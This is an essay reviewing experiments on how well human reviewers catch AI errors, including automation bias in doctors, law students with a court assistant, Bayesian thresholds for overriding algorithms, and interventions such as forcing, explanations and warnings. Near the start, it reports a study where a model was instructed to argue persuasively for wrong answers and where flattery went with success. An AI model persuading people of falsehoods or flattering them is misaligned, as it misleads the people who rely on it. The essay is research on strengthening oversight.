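A reviewer who can't judge individual answers might still notice that an assistant keeps giving bad advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this. In the first, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested how much this record affected the students' trust.

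In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, they didn't.

| How often the assistant persuaded people | Always right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. The questions were hard enough that people in a trial run were right only 47% of the time, so students had little chance of spotting the errors themselves. Similarly, few participants in the heart-sound experiment realised that the AI was failing.

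Feedback worked well here partly because the pattern was simple. Feedback didn't help people judge the algorithm in Green and Chen's experiments, where outcomes depended partly on luck. A real assistant that is wrong 5% of the time would also be much harder to judge than one that is always wrong.

The third experiment comes close to testing whether fluent text is more persuasive than a bare recommendation. Some participants had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a line with its recommended answer. The conversations were substantially more persuasive. In the fourth experiment, participants relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

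Being correct also gave the assistant's arguments little advantage in conversation. The assistant was more persuasive when it argued for a correct answer than for a wrong one only if people were already very confident in their own answer. Most real assistants aren't instructed to defend falsehoods, but the result suggests that people can't rely on wrong arguments sounding weaker than right ones.

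### Doctors and written diagnoses

Professionals should be better at recognising bad arguments in their own field. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

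Doctors with the flawed recommendations named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. They also scored lower on a broader measure of diagnostic reasoning that included their evidence and proposed next steps (73.3% compared with 84.9%). About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

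These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the errors in the other cases didn't lower accuracy in these three, the doctors were right in about 62% of the cases with bad advice. They may have avoided more errors than they fell for, although some of them probably never read the advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows how much worse the doctors did with wrong advice than with correct advice, but not whether they would have done better unaided.

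*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, September 2026), a smaller study, compared doctors' diagnoses with and without AI assistance. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half, chosen at random, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of the assisted consultations and 62.3% of the unassisted ones.

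The assistant also ran in the background when doctors couldn't see it, so the researchers knew what it would have suggested. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see the suggestion made the same mistake 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for those who couldn't. Doctors would therefore have made many of the mistakes that look like automation bias anyway. The 17-point difference could be due to chance, but the study had so few doctors that it could also easily have missed a real effect. The cases were deliberately difficult, the doctors had no other reference material, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

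### Which errors stand out

Hospitals also use language models to draft records. An October 2026 trial in a children's emergency department randomly assigned patients' discharge documents to AI drafting or the standard template. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, reports what clinicians did with the 58 AI drafts in the analysis:

| Type of error in the draft | Errors | Caught |
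|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the patient's record | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Abbreviation written out wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) |

A clinician who knows what happened to the child can easily notice an unsupported statement. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it replaces something that was in the notes and can read well. To catch it, the clinician has to compare the draft with the original notes word by word, which removes much of the benefit of having a draft.

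Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so someone who saw only a log of edits would have thought they reviewed the drafts carefully. The share of outputs that reviewers change is an even poorer measure of careful review for long documents than for single scores, because a reviewer can fix one sentence and miss the error in the next. None of the mistakes left in the doctors' final records was serious, but 58 drafts are too few to rule out rare dangerous ones.

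Editing can also make a draft worse. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, describes a 2025 study in South Korea in which six emergency doctors wrote discharge notes for 50 cases with and without AI drafts. The edited drafts were better than the notes the doctors wrote themselves, but less complete than the drafts before editing (4.23 compared with 4.34 out of 5). The doctors apparently removed some useful material along with any errors.

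The size of an error can matter as well as its type. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, July 2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters then saw an AI's ratings and reasons, with a warning to check them and not copy them. The researchers had changed some of the AI's ratings by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to check against the video.

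The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Sele and Chugunova's participants were no better at spotting large errors than small ones, but they had little to check the predictions against, while the teaching experts had just watched the video.

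But the catch rate here measures only how often experts disagreed with the AI's rating. They had already given their own scores, and they changed them about as rarely when the AI was wrong (21% of the time) as when it was right (17%). Their scores became somewhat more accurate after they saw the AI's unaltered ratings, but the study had no comparison group that watched and rated again without seeing the AI's ratings.

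The AI's written reasons were sometimes valuable. One identified an error that all 12 experts had accepted in a video on cell division, where the narrator placed DNA copying at the wrong stage. An accuracy score of 2 alone would have been much harder to learn from.

### Quotations that reviewers could check

The most favourable result comes from debt cases. If a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which the court should grant only if the paperwork meets certain legal requirements. Staff at the Los Angeles court review up to 30,000 such requests a year and spend about four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases where the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough that it should have been denied.

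The researchers built an assistant that checks each requirement and gives a recommendation with quotations from the case file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave half of them the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. The table shows how often decisions were right on five of the seven requirements. On the other two, students were right at least 95% of the time without the assistant.

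| Requirement | Students alone | Students with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and suit filed in time | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Everyone who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

Help was most useful for finding facts that could be anywhere in a file averaging about 55 pages. A student might need minutes to find the date of the last payment, but only seconds to check a quotation that gives it. The software also discarded any quotation it couldn't find in the file, so students didn't have to worry about invented ones. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study had a much harder job. They received suggestions about what to research, then had to find the evidence and understand an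 unfamiliar field well enough to interpret it.

A quotation is less useful when a document is missing from the file, because no passage can prove its absence. The student then has to search the file anyway or trust that the assistant looked in the right place.

The average in the last row of the table is almost the same with and without the assistant, but students with it found 94% of the 18 requests that didn't match the complaint, compared with 61% for students without it. They also rejected slightly more valid requests. The mismatches were creditors' errors, not the assistant's. When the assistant was wrong, students who used it still gave the right answer most of the time, though slightly less often than students without it. The assistant was right often enough for its benefits to outweigh this.

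The court's reviewers might gain more or less from the assistant than the students did. They have more experience but less time, and the students worked from an explicit checklist, which may have improved the accuracy of both groups. The court has much to improve, since it rejected none of a sample of 92 requests, although six had serious defects. Staff who use the assistant every day may also stop opening the quotations after a few months. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court of how the assistant's effects change over time.

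## When does a person with an algorithm do better than the algorithm alone?

Law students with the AI assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on four of the five requirements where the Los Angeles researchers compared the two. This result is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

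The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result into Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Across 370 results, people with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

| | g, compared with the better of human and AI |
|---|---|
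| All results | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, such as writing a text | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| AI was stronger alone | −0.54 |
| People were stronger alone | +0.46 |

One set of experiments in the analysis shows how much the last two rows matter. It covered three tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate in each. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers. In another, they identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI did alone. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Both tasks left plenty of room for people and the AI to correct each other's errors. If their errors had been unrelated,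 at least one of the two would have been right on 88% of the hotel reviews. But people who detect fakes only slightly better than chance have almost no basis for deciding when the AI is wrong.

Results varied very widely between experiments, and Recchia and colleagues note that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect in either direction. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 results went into the second figure, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the pattern is much the same as in the earlier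 analysis, even though the set of studies is almost entirely different.

Some recent experiments are exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, which was 71% accurate. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's help scored about 10% higher than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

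The average may also be too pessimistic about experienced reviewers. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had told participants the right answers during the task. When participants saw the AI's explanations but not the right answers, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31). When they saw both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.3), though that estimate rests on 24 results and could be due to chance. Perhaps people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to believe. However, none of these studies varied feedback within an experiment. Green and Chen's 2019 experiment did, and feedback made bail predictions worse.

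### How strong must the reviewer's evidence be?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the right way to combine an algorithm's output with a reviewer's own evidence. It uses odds, so a probability of 90% becomes 9 to 1:

posterior odds = algorithm's odds × likelihood ratio of the reviewer's evidence

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a piece of evidence if the algorithm's answer is right, divided by the chance of seeing it if the answer is wrong.

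Suppose a credit model gives a shopkeeper a 90% chance of repaying, and nine in ten such applicants do repay. In conversation, the loan officer learns that the shop has just lost its biggest customer, which isn't in the model's data. If such losses are five times as common among people who default as among people who repay, the likelihood ratio is 1/5, and the odds of repayment fall from 9:1 to 9:5, a probability of 64%. This soft information is valuable, but repayment is still more likely than default. If refusing a good borrower is as bad as lending to one who defaults, the officer should override the model only when what she learns is more than nine times as common among people who default as among people who repay.

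She would need evidence of more than 99 to 1 to overrule a prediction made with 99% confidence, but only more than 1.5 to 1 if the confidence is 60%. The break-even rule gives the same ratios for an algorithm's overall accuracy. These ratios assume that the model's confidence is justified. If only three-quarters of the applicants it rates 90% likely to repay actually do, evidence of more than 3 to 1 is enough.

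The required strength of evidence also changes when one mistake is worse than the other. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that a reviewer's information has value only if it can move the probability across the point where the best action changes. If missing a disease is five times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above one in six. When the AI puts that probability at 10%, evidence of just over 1.8 to 1 for the disease justifies treatment. When the AI puts it at 90%, the doctor needs evidence of more than 45 to 1 against the disease to justify not treating.

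The reviewer's evidence must also be new to the algorithm. Suppose the shopkeeper's file shows several late payments, which are three times as common among people who default. The model would have put the odds of repayment at 27 to 1 without the late payments, but it has already counted them and lowered the odds to 9 to 1. An officer who counts them again gets 3 to 1. After allowing for the lost customer, she reaches 3 to 5, a 38% chance of repayment, and refuses the loan. If she had not counted the late payments again, she would have reached the correct figure of 64%.

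Lay people in Green and Chen's experiments and radiologists in Agarwal's made this kind of mistake. Partly overlapping evidence is even harder to handle. The lost customer may already show up as a falling bank balance, which is one of the model's inputs. The loan officer would then need to know how much more common such losses are among defaulters than among borrowers with similar balances who repay, and hardly any officer would know that.

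### Rare errors

People searching for something, such as a weapon in a luggage X-ray, tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Boredom may be part of the reason, but even a perfectly attentive reviewer should catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. The table is for a hypothetical reviewer who has a d′ of 2, higher than nearly all the real reviewers described so far, and always uses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. The last two columns are per 1,000 cases.

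| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Best catch rate | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 421 | 79 |
| 10% | 46% | 46 | 16 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 | 0.5 |

When 1% of recommendations are wrong, this reviewer should let nine out of ten errors through. If she caught 84% of them, then in 1,000 recommendations she would fix about eight errors and spoil about 157 correct outputs. Experiments with many planted errors will therefore often overstate the catch rate in a workplace with an accurate algorithm, even if the staff there are just as able and careful.

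### Errors that people and algorithms share

Reviewers are also less useful if they make mistakes on the same cases as the algorithm, as they may when an X-ray is blurred or a question is badly worded. In Shi and colleagues' comparison on questions related to AI safety, the unassisted committees and the model were both wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors had been unrelated.

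Shi and colleagues found that people's errors overlapped less with a model's errors than a second model's errors did. The correlation between errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones, was 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between the two models they compared. At least with those models, a human check therefore adds more variety in errors than a second AI does.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Combining people's diagnoses with those of AI systems gave better results than either source alone, because the two tended to make different errors. Berger, Burton and colleagues note that such gains are well documented when a formula combines independent judgements. A reviewer who has already seen the AI's answer has a harder job, because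 her own judgement may no longer be independent and she has to combine the two in her head.

### Testing whether experts know something extra

An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still have information that would improve it. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this. The test pairs cases in which the algorithm's inputs are identical, then swaps the expert's two decisions in each pair. If the expert knows nothing beyond those inputs, the swaps should improve the decisions about as often as they make them worse.

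One study covered 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel, seen at three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, including 99% of those who turned out to need hospital care, but only 55% of their decisions were right in hindsight. A standard points score estimates risk from nine facts about each patient. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have caught 98% of the patients who needed care, and 60% of the decisions would have been right. The score therefore did about as well as the doctors, or slightly better.

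Yet the doctors did have information that the score leaves out. A doctor can ask, for example, whether a patient takes blood thinners. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have made the results worse in 42 pairs and better in only two. Admission might itself have made an urgent procedure more likely, which would make the doctors' decisions look better than they were, but a separate specialist usually decided on procedures.

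The test shows that useful information exists but doesn't measure how much it helps. In the other 956 pairs, the swap changed nothing because the two patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, looked for cases where people add information. Their method groups cases that none of the algorithms under consideration can distinguish, then checks whether experts can distinguish them. They applied it to eight leading algorithms that read chest X-rays for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Radiologists were no better than the algorithms across all 500 X-rays. But in the 148 X-rays (about 30%) for which all eight algorithms gave a positive result, three radiologists could partly distinguish the patients who had the condition from those who didn't.

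Researchers can identify this group in advance because it depends only on the algorithms' outputs. It is less clear whether the radiologists should have overruled the algorithms in this group. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not.

| | Wrong positives corrected (of 42) | Correct positives overturned (of 106) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 18 (43%) | 17 (16%) |
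| Radiologist 2 | 20 (48%) | 29 (27%) |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 (19%) | 7 (7%) |

If their answers had replaced the algorithms', two of the radiologists would each have gained one correct answer and the other would have lost nine. By Bayes' rule, a radiologist's "no" justifies overriding a positive result only if it favours a healthy lung by more than the odds that the result is right, which were about 2.5 to 1 in this group. The first radiologist's "no" favoured a healthy lung by about 2.7 to 1, which is just enough, and the second's by only 1.7 to 1. A formula that used their answers to adjust the probability could still have given better estimates.

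Shah and colleagues also criticise this line of research for testing whether experts have information but not whether that information should change a decision. They compared an AI model with five radiologists on five chest conditions. The radiologists' answers improved the model's probabilities considerably. But when the researchers treated a false alarm as five times as bad as a missed disease, about 97% of the sharpest disagreements between radiologist and model gave no reason to change the decision.

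### Choosing who may override

If some reviewers are better than the algorithm, as a minority of bail judges seem to be, an organisation could let only them override it. It would first have to identify them, and how often reviewers agree with the algorithm is an ambiguous guide to their skill. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared people's judgements of how similar faces look with the outputs of six face-recognition systems. Nearly 4,000 people also took a standard test of face recognition. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports that those with higher scores agreed more with the algorithms.

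A reviewer who rarely disagrees with such a system may therefore be skilled rather than careless. But people whose judgements resemble the algorithm's may also mistake the same lookalikes for matches. The study compared separate judgements, so it can't show how many false matches the strong recognisers would catch. Agreement also sometimes differed between Black and white faces, and the size of the difference varied by system, so a reviewer who suits one system may not suit another. Dobolyi told CU Boulder Today that organisations should test people's skill at the task just as they would test a model.

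A face test is quick, and the right answers are known. In most offices, managers would have to judge reviewers by their past overrides, which takes a lot of data. Suppose 60% of a reviewer's overrides are right, when more than 50% must be right to improve accuracy. Her employer would need about 200 overrides with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If she overrides 13% of recommendations, that means roughly 1,500 cases, and more where selective labels hide some outcomes. An employer who picks the people with the best records after a few dozen overrides will mostly be selecting on luck.

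### Choosing the cases

Another option is to let the algorithm decide most cases and send people only those where they are likely to help. Shah and colleagues tested this with their X-ray data, using a score that estimates, before anybody looks at an X-ray, how much a radiologist's answer would improve the decision. When both kinds of mistake counted equally and radiologists had time for 10% of the X-rays, choosing X-rays by this score raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. Choosing those where the model was least certain raised it by 7.4 points, and choosing at random raised it by 3.9.

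These gains are much larger than most organisations could expect. When radiologists saw the best-chosen half of the X-rays, accuracy rose by 33 points, so the model must have been wrong on at least a third of them by itself. Almost any review would improve the results of a model that weak. The radiologists also never had to decide whether to override the model, because a formula combined each radiologist's answer with the model's prediction.

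Choosing between a person's answer and an AI's in each case is much harder when the two are about equally good. Shi and colleagues tested several rules for making this choice across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human–AI pairings. Even the best rule for each combination, picked afterwards, did 0.3 points worse on average than always using the better of the two.

Confidence was a weak guide to who was right. The AUC here is the probability that a correct answer carries more confidence than a wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.73 for one model and 0.68 for the other. Agreement among the three people on a committee was an even weaker guide, with an AUC of 0.64.

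More informative confidence ratings from the algorithm would help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which all the AI advisers were 66% accurate, but some gave confidence ratings that better separated their right answers from their wrong ones. When the AUC for this separation was 0.1 higher, joint accuracy was about two percentage points higher, relative to the better of person and AI alone.

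However, when cases are selected for review based on the AI's confidence, a wrong answer given with high confidence never reaches a reviewer, and private information that could have exposed the error goes unused. Shah and colleagues also warn that a selection rule built on the wrong costs can withhold human review from particular groups of patients, and they recommend checking which groups lose it.

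## Which changes to the review process help people catch more errors?

Organisations can also ask reviewers for an opinion before showing them the AI's answer, explain the answer, warn that it may be wrong, or pay reviewers for accuracy. The most valuable changes would help reviewers tell right answers from wrong ones, not just make them override the AI more often. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review, cognitive forcing and deliberation have had some positive effects, while several other methods have had no effect or a negative one.

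### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces cognitive forcing to fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt people who might otherwise settle for the first plausible answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 people on Mechanical Turk. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

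Forcing took three forms. Some people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer, some waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. In the ordinary versions, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time in the ordinary versions and 48% of the time with forcing. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with forcing. But people who worked without AI found it 49% of the time for the same meals, so forcing reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy.

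Across all meals, 57% of choices were right with forcing and 56% without it. The 19-point gain on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong should have raised the total by nearly five points, so people with forcing probably did about five points worse on the meals where the AI was right. That estimate is rough, and the difference could be due to chance. If it's correct, forcing would reduce overall accuracy with an AI that is right 90% of the time, because in 1,000 cases people would correct 19 more of the AI's errors but get 45 more cases wrong where the AI was right.

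The three kinds of forcing didn't differ significantly, so Buçinca and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than the other two. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested answering first with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of a particular disease. Eleven saw the AI's answers immediately, and eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's.

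The table compares the two experiments. The X-ray figures cover only findings that experts usually agree on, and the figures for correct advice about meals are the rough estimates above.

| | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected correct advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals, advice shown immediately | 36% | 28% | 0.2 |
| Meals, cognitive forcing | 52% | 33% | 0.5 |
| X-rays, advice shown immediately | 62% | 4% | 2.1 |
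| X-rays, own answer first | 66% | 6% | 2.0 |

(The d′ is high for the X-rays partly because most of the 33 findings were plainly absent from any given dog.)

Cognitive forcing may have slightly helped people in the meal study tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. Answering first made radiologists in the X-ray study more willing to disagree with the AI, but not measurably more accurate. Across all findings, they were right 90% of the time when they answered first and 91% when they saw the AI's answers immediately, while the AI alone was right 94% of the time. The X-ray study was too small to detect modest differences in accuracy.

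The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 initial answers, which was about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI, apparently because they had already made up their minds. Answering first didn't take longer overall, but these radiologists found the AI less useful. Answering first also didn't help in the heart-sound experiment.

People may also resist cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants considered the forcing versions more complex, and that people who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. People who enjoy hard thinking gained more from forcing on the full task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient. When the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2% to 11%. Other people's rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient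 to remove.

### Explanations

An explanation should help a reviewer reject a recommendation that rests on bad reasoning, but it also gives the reviewer an argument for accepting the recommendation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested which effect is stronger. Online participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted phrases that supported the AI's answer.

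People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence rating judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. People working with the AI also outperformed both in the other two tasks, a result called complementarity. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. In the beer and LSAT tasks, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the explanations mostly made people agree with the AI more often.

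With book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing such obvious mistakes.

When the AI was unsure, highlighting evidence for both possible answers led people to agree with it less often. The AI was more likely to be wrong in those cases, but people's overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Doubting the AI doesn't improve accuracy if people can't work out the correct answer themselves. Explanations written by a person didn't help significantly either.

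Showing people how a model works can make its mistakes harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment, but the predictions were the same in every version.

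The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were far too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct these predictions than people who couldn't. They also didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made them more accurate.

The formula may have distracted people from the odd apartments. In the fourth experiment, some people saw a note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. In the third, people estimated each price before seeing the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the first two experiments. This comparison is modest evidence that estimating first helps, because it is between separate experiments rather than randomly assigned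 groups.

The note worked by telling people what to look at. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tested a similar idea with 56 medical students and doctors. Participants judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, and the AI was wrong on six. Half could open a card that named the part of the image to check and the signs to look for there. The card gave no argument for the AI's answer. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where participants looked.

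When the AI was wrong, people with the card option looked back and forth between its answer and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 times for the others. They also looked at the X-ray for 5.1 seconds, compared with 4.3. The increases were smaller when the AI was right.

The effect on decisions is much less certain. People with the card option rejected 56.5% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51.2% for the others. The difference is only about nine decisions out of 168 in each group, and Han and colleagues don't treat it as evidence of better diagnosis. People who look in the right place can still misinterpret what they see, as clinicians did when they followed a biased model despite seeing explanations of it.

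Explanations seem to help most when they point reviewers to evidence they can judge for themselves, such as the quotations from case files that helped the law students in Los Angeles. Highlighted phrases in a beer review, by contrast, mainly show why the AI's answer is plausible.

### Warnings that the AI makes mistakes

A warning is easy to add and could either prompt people to check the AI's answers or just make them trust it less. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 616 people in three experiments classified pictures of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. The AI was right about most samples but always wrong about one kind, such as those with 60% dark cells. Participants later classified more samples without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its bias.

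The table gives the share of these samples that people misclassified. For the groups with AI, the catch rate is 100% minus the figure in the middle column. Figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| | With the AI's advice | Later, without it |
|---|---|---|
| *Experiment 1* | | |
| No information | 29% | 19% |
| Told that 80% of the AI's advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| Told that 20% of the AI's advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
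| *Experiment 2* | | |
| No warning | 30% | 28% |
| General warning about errors and bias | 17% | 14% |
| *Experiment 3* | | |
| No warning | 35% | 24% |
| General warning about errors and bias | 32% | 15% |
| Never had the AI's advice | 4% | 6% |

The second experiment gives the clearest evidence that warnings help. In the first, the only significant difference was between people told about the 20% error rate and people told nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. In the third, which repeated the second with an extra group, warned and unwarned people didn't differ significantly while using the AI or afterwards.

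Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning protected people from adopting the AI's bias, because once the AI was off, unwarned people made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, while warned people did not. But this doesn't show that warned people made fewer errors than unwarned people, and the direct comparison between those two groups was inconclusive. Together, the experiments suggest that a warning somewhat reduces the errors people carry over, though by how much is uncertain.

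The warnings didn't noticeably increase false overrides, which stayed at around 1–2% in the second experiment. That is encouraging, but the task was so easy that anyone who doubted the AI's advice could see the right answer in the picture. In the first experiment, people given no information estimated the AI's error rate quite accurately (22%, against a true rate of 17%), yet they followed its wrong advice the most.

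Results were less favourable on harder questions. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered two difficult LSAT logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered first, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of the LSAT advice was wrong.

One group saw plain advice, a second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with the model's lowest-confidence words highlighted. A fourth group saw an argument for an answer but had to work out the answer themselves. The table covers LSAT answers where the advice conflicted with the person's first answer.

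| | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected correct advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 44% | 34% | 0.3 |
| Reminder to verify | 56% | 29% | 0.7 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.4 |
| Answer implied but not stated | 63% | 42% | 0.5 |

Highlighting produced nearly the largest increase in the catch rate but hardly improved discrimination, meaning people's ability to accept good advice more often than bad, because they also rejected much more of the correct advice. Only the reminder improved discrimination significantly, and it took people little extra time. But this result comes from two questions and only just reached significance, and none of the methods improved discrimination significantly in the bean task. Final accuracy on the LSAT questions didn't differ significantly between the groups. Bo and colleagues also warn that people who see the same reminder every day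 may learn to ignore it.

### Effort, pay and attitudes

Cognitive forcing adds work whether or not the reviewer agrees with the AI, but many offices add work only when the reviewer disagrees, for example by requiring a written reason or a supervisor's approval. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tested a mild form of this extra work for disagreeing with 2,784 people online. Participants saw ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions and checked whether an AI had extracted the right number from each. Half the participants could reject a number with one click, while the other half also had to type the correct number.

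Having to type a correction made people less willing to reject numbers. They caught fewer errors but also rejected fewer correct numbers. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

Four of the seven numbers that counted towards these results were wrong. In an office where nine out of ten numbers are right, it matters much more to avoid overriding correct ones, so the same small obstacle to overriding could raise accuracy. Where missed errors are the main concern, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether each number is right and another correct the rejected ones. The first group would then have no reason to accept a doubtful number to avoid extra work.

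Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small and most people couldn't win it, but Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' payments for each correct prediction didn't help either.

The kinds of error people missed suggest why paying them may not be enough:

| Type of error in the AI's number | Caught |
|---|---|
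| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right number for a different year or category of emissions | about 77% |
| Number that breaks the reporting rules | 31% |

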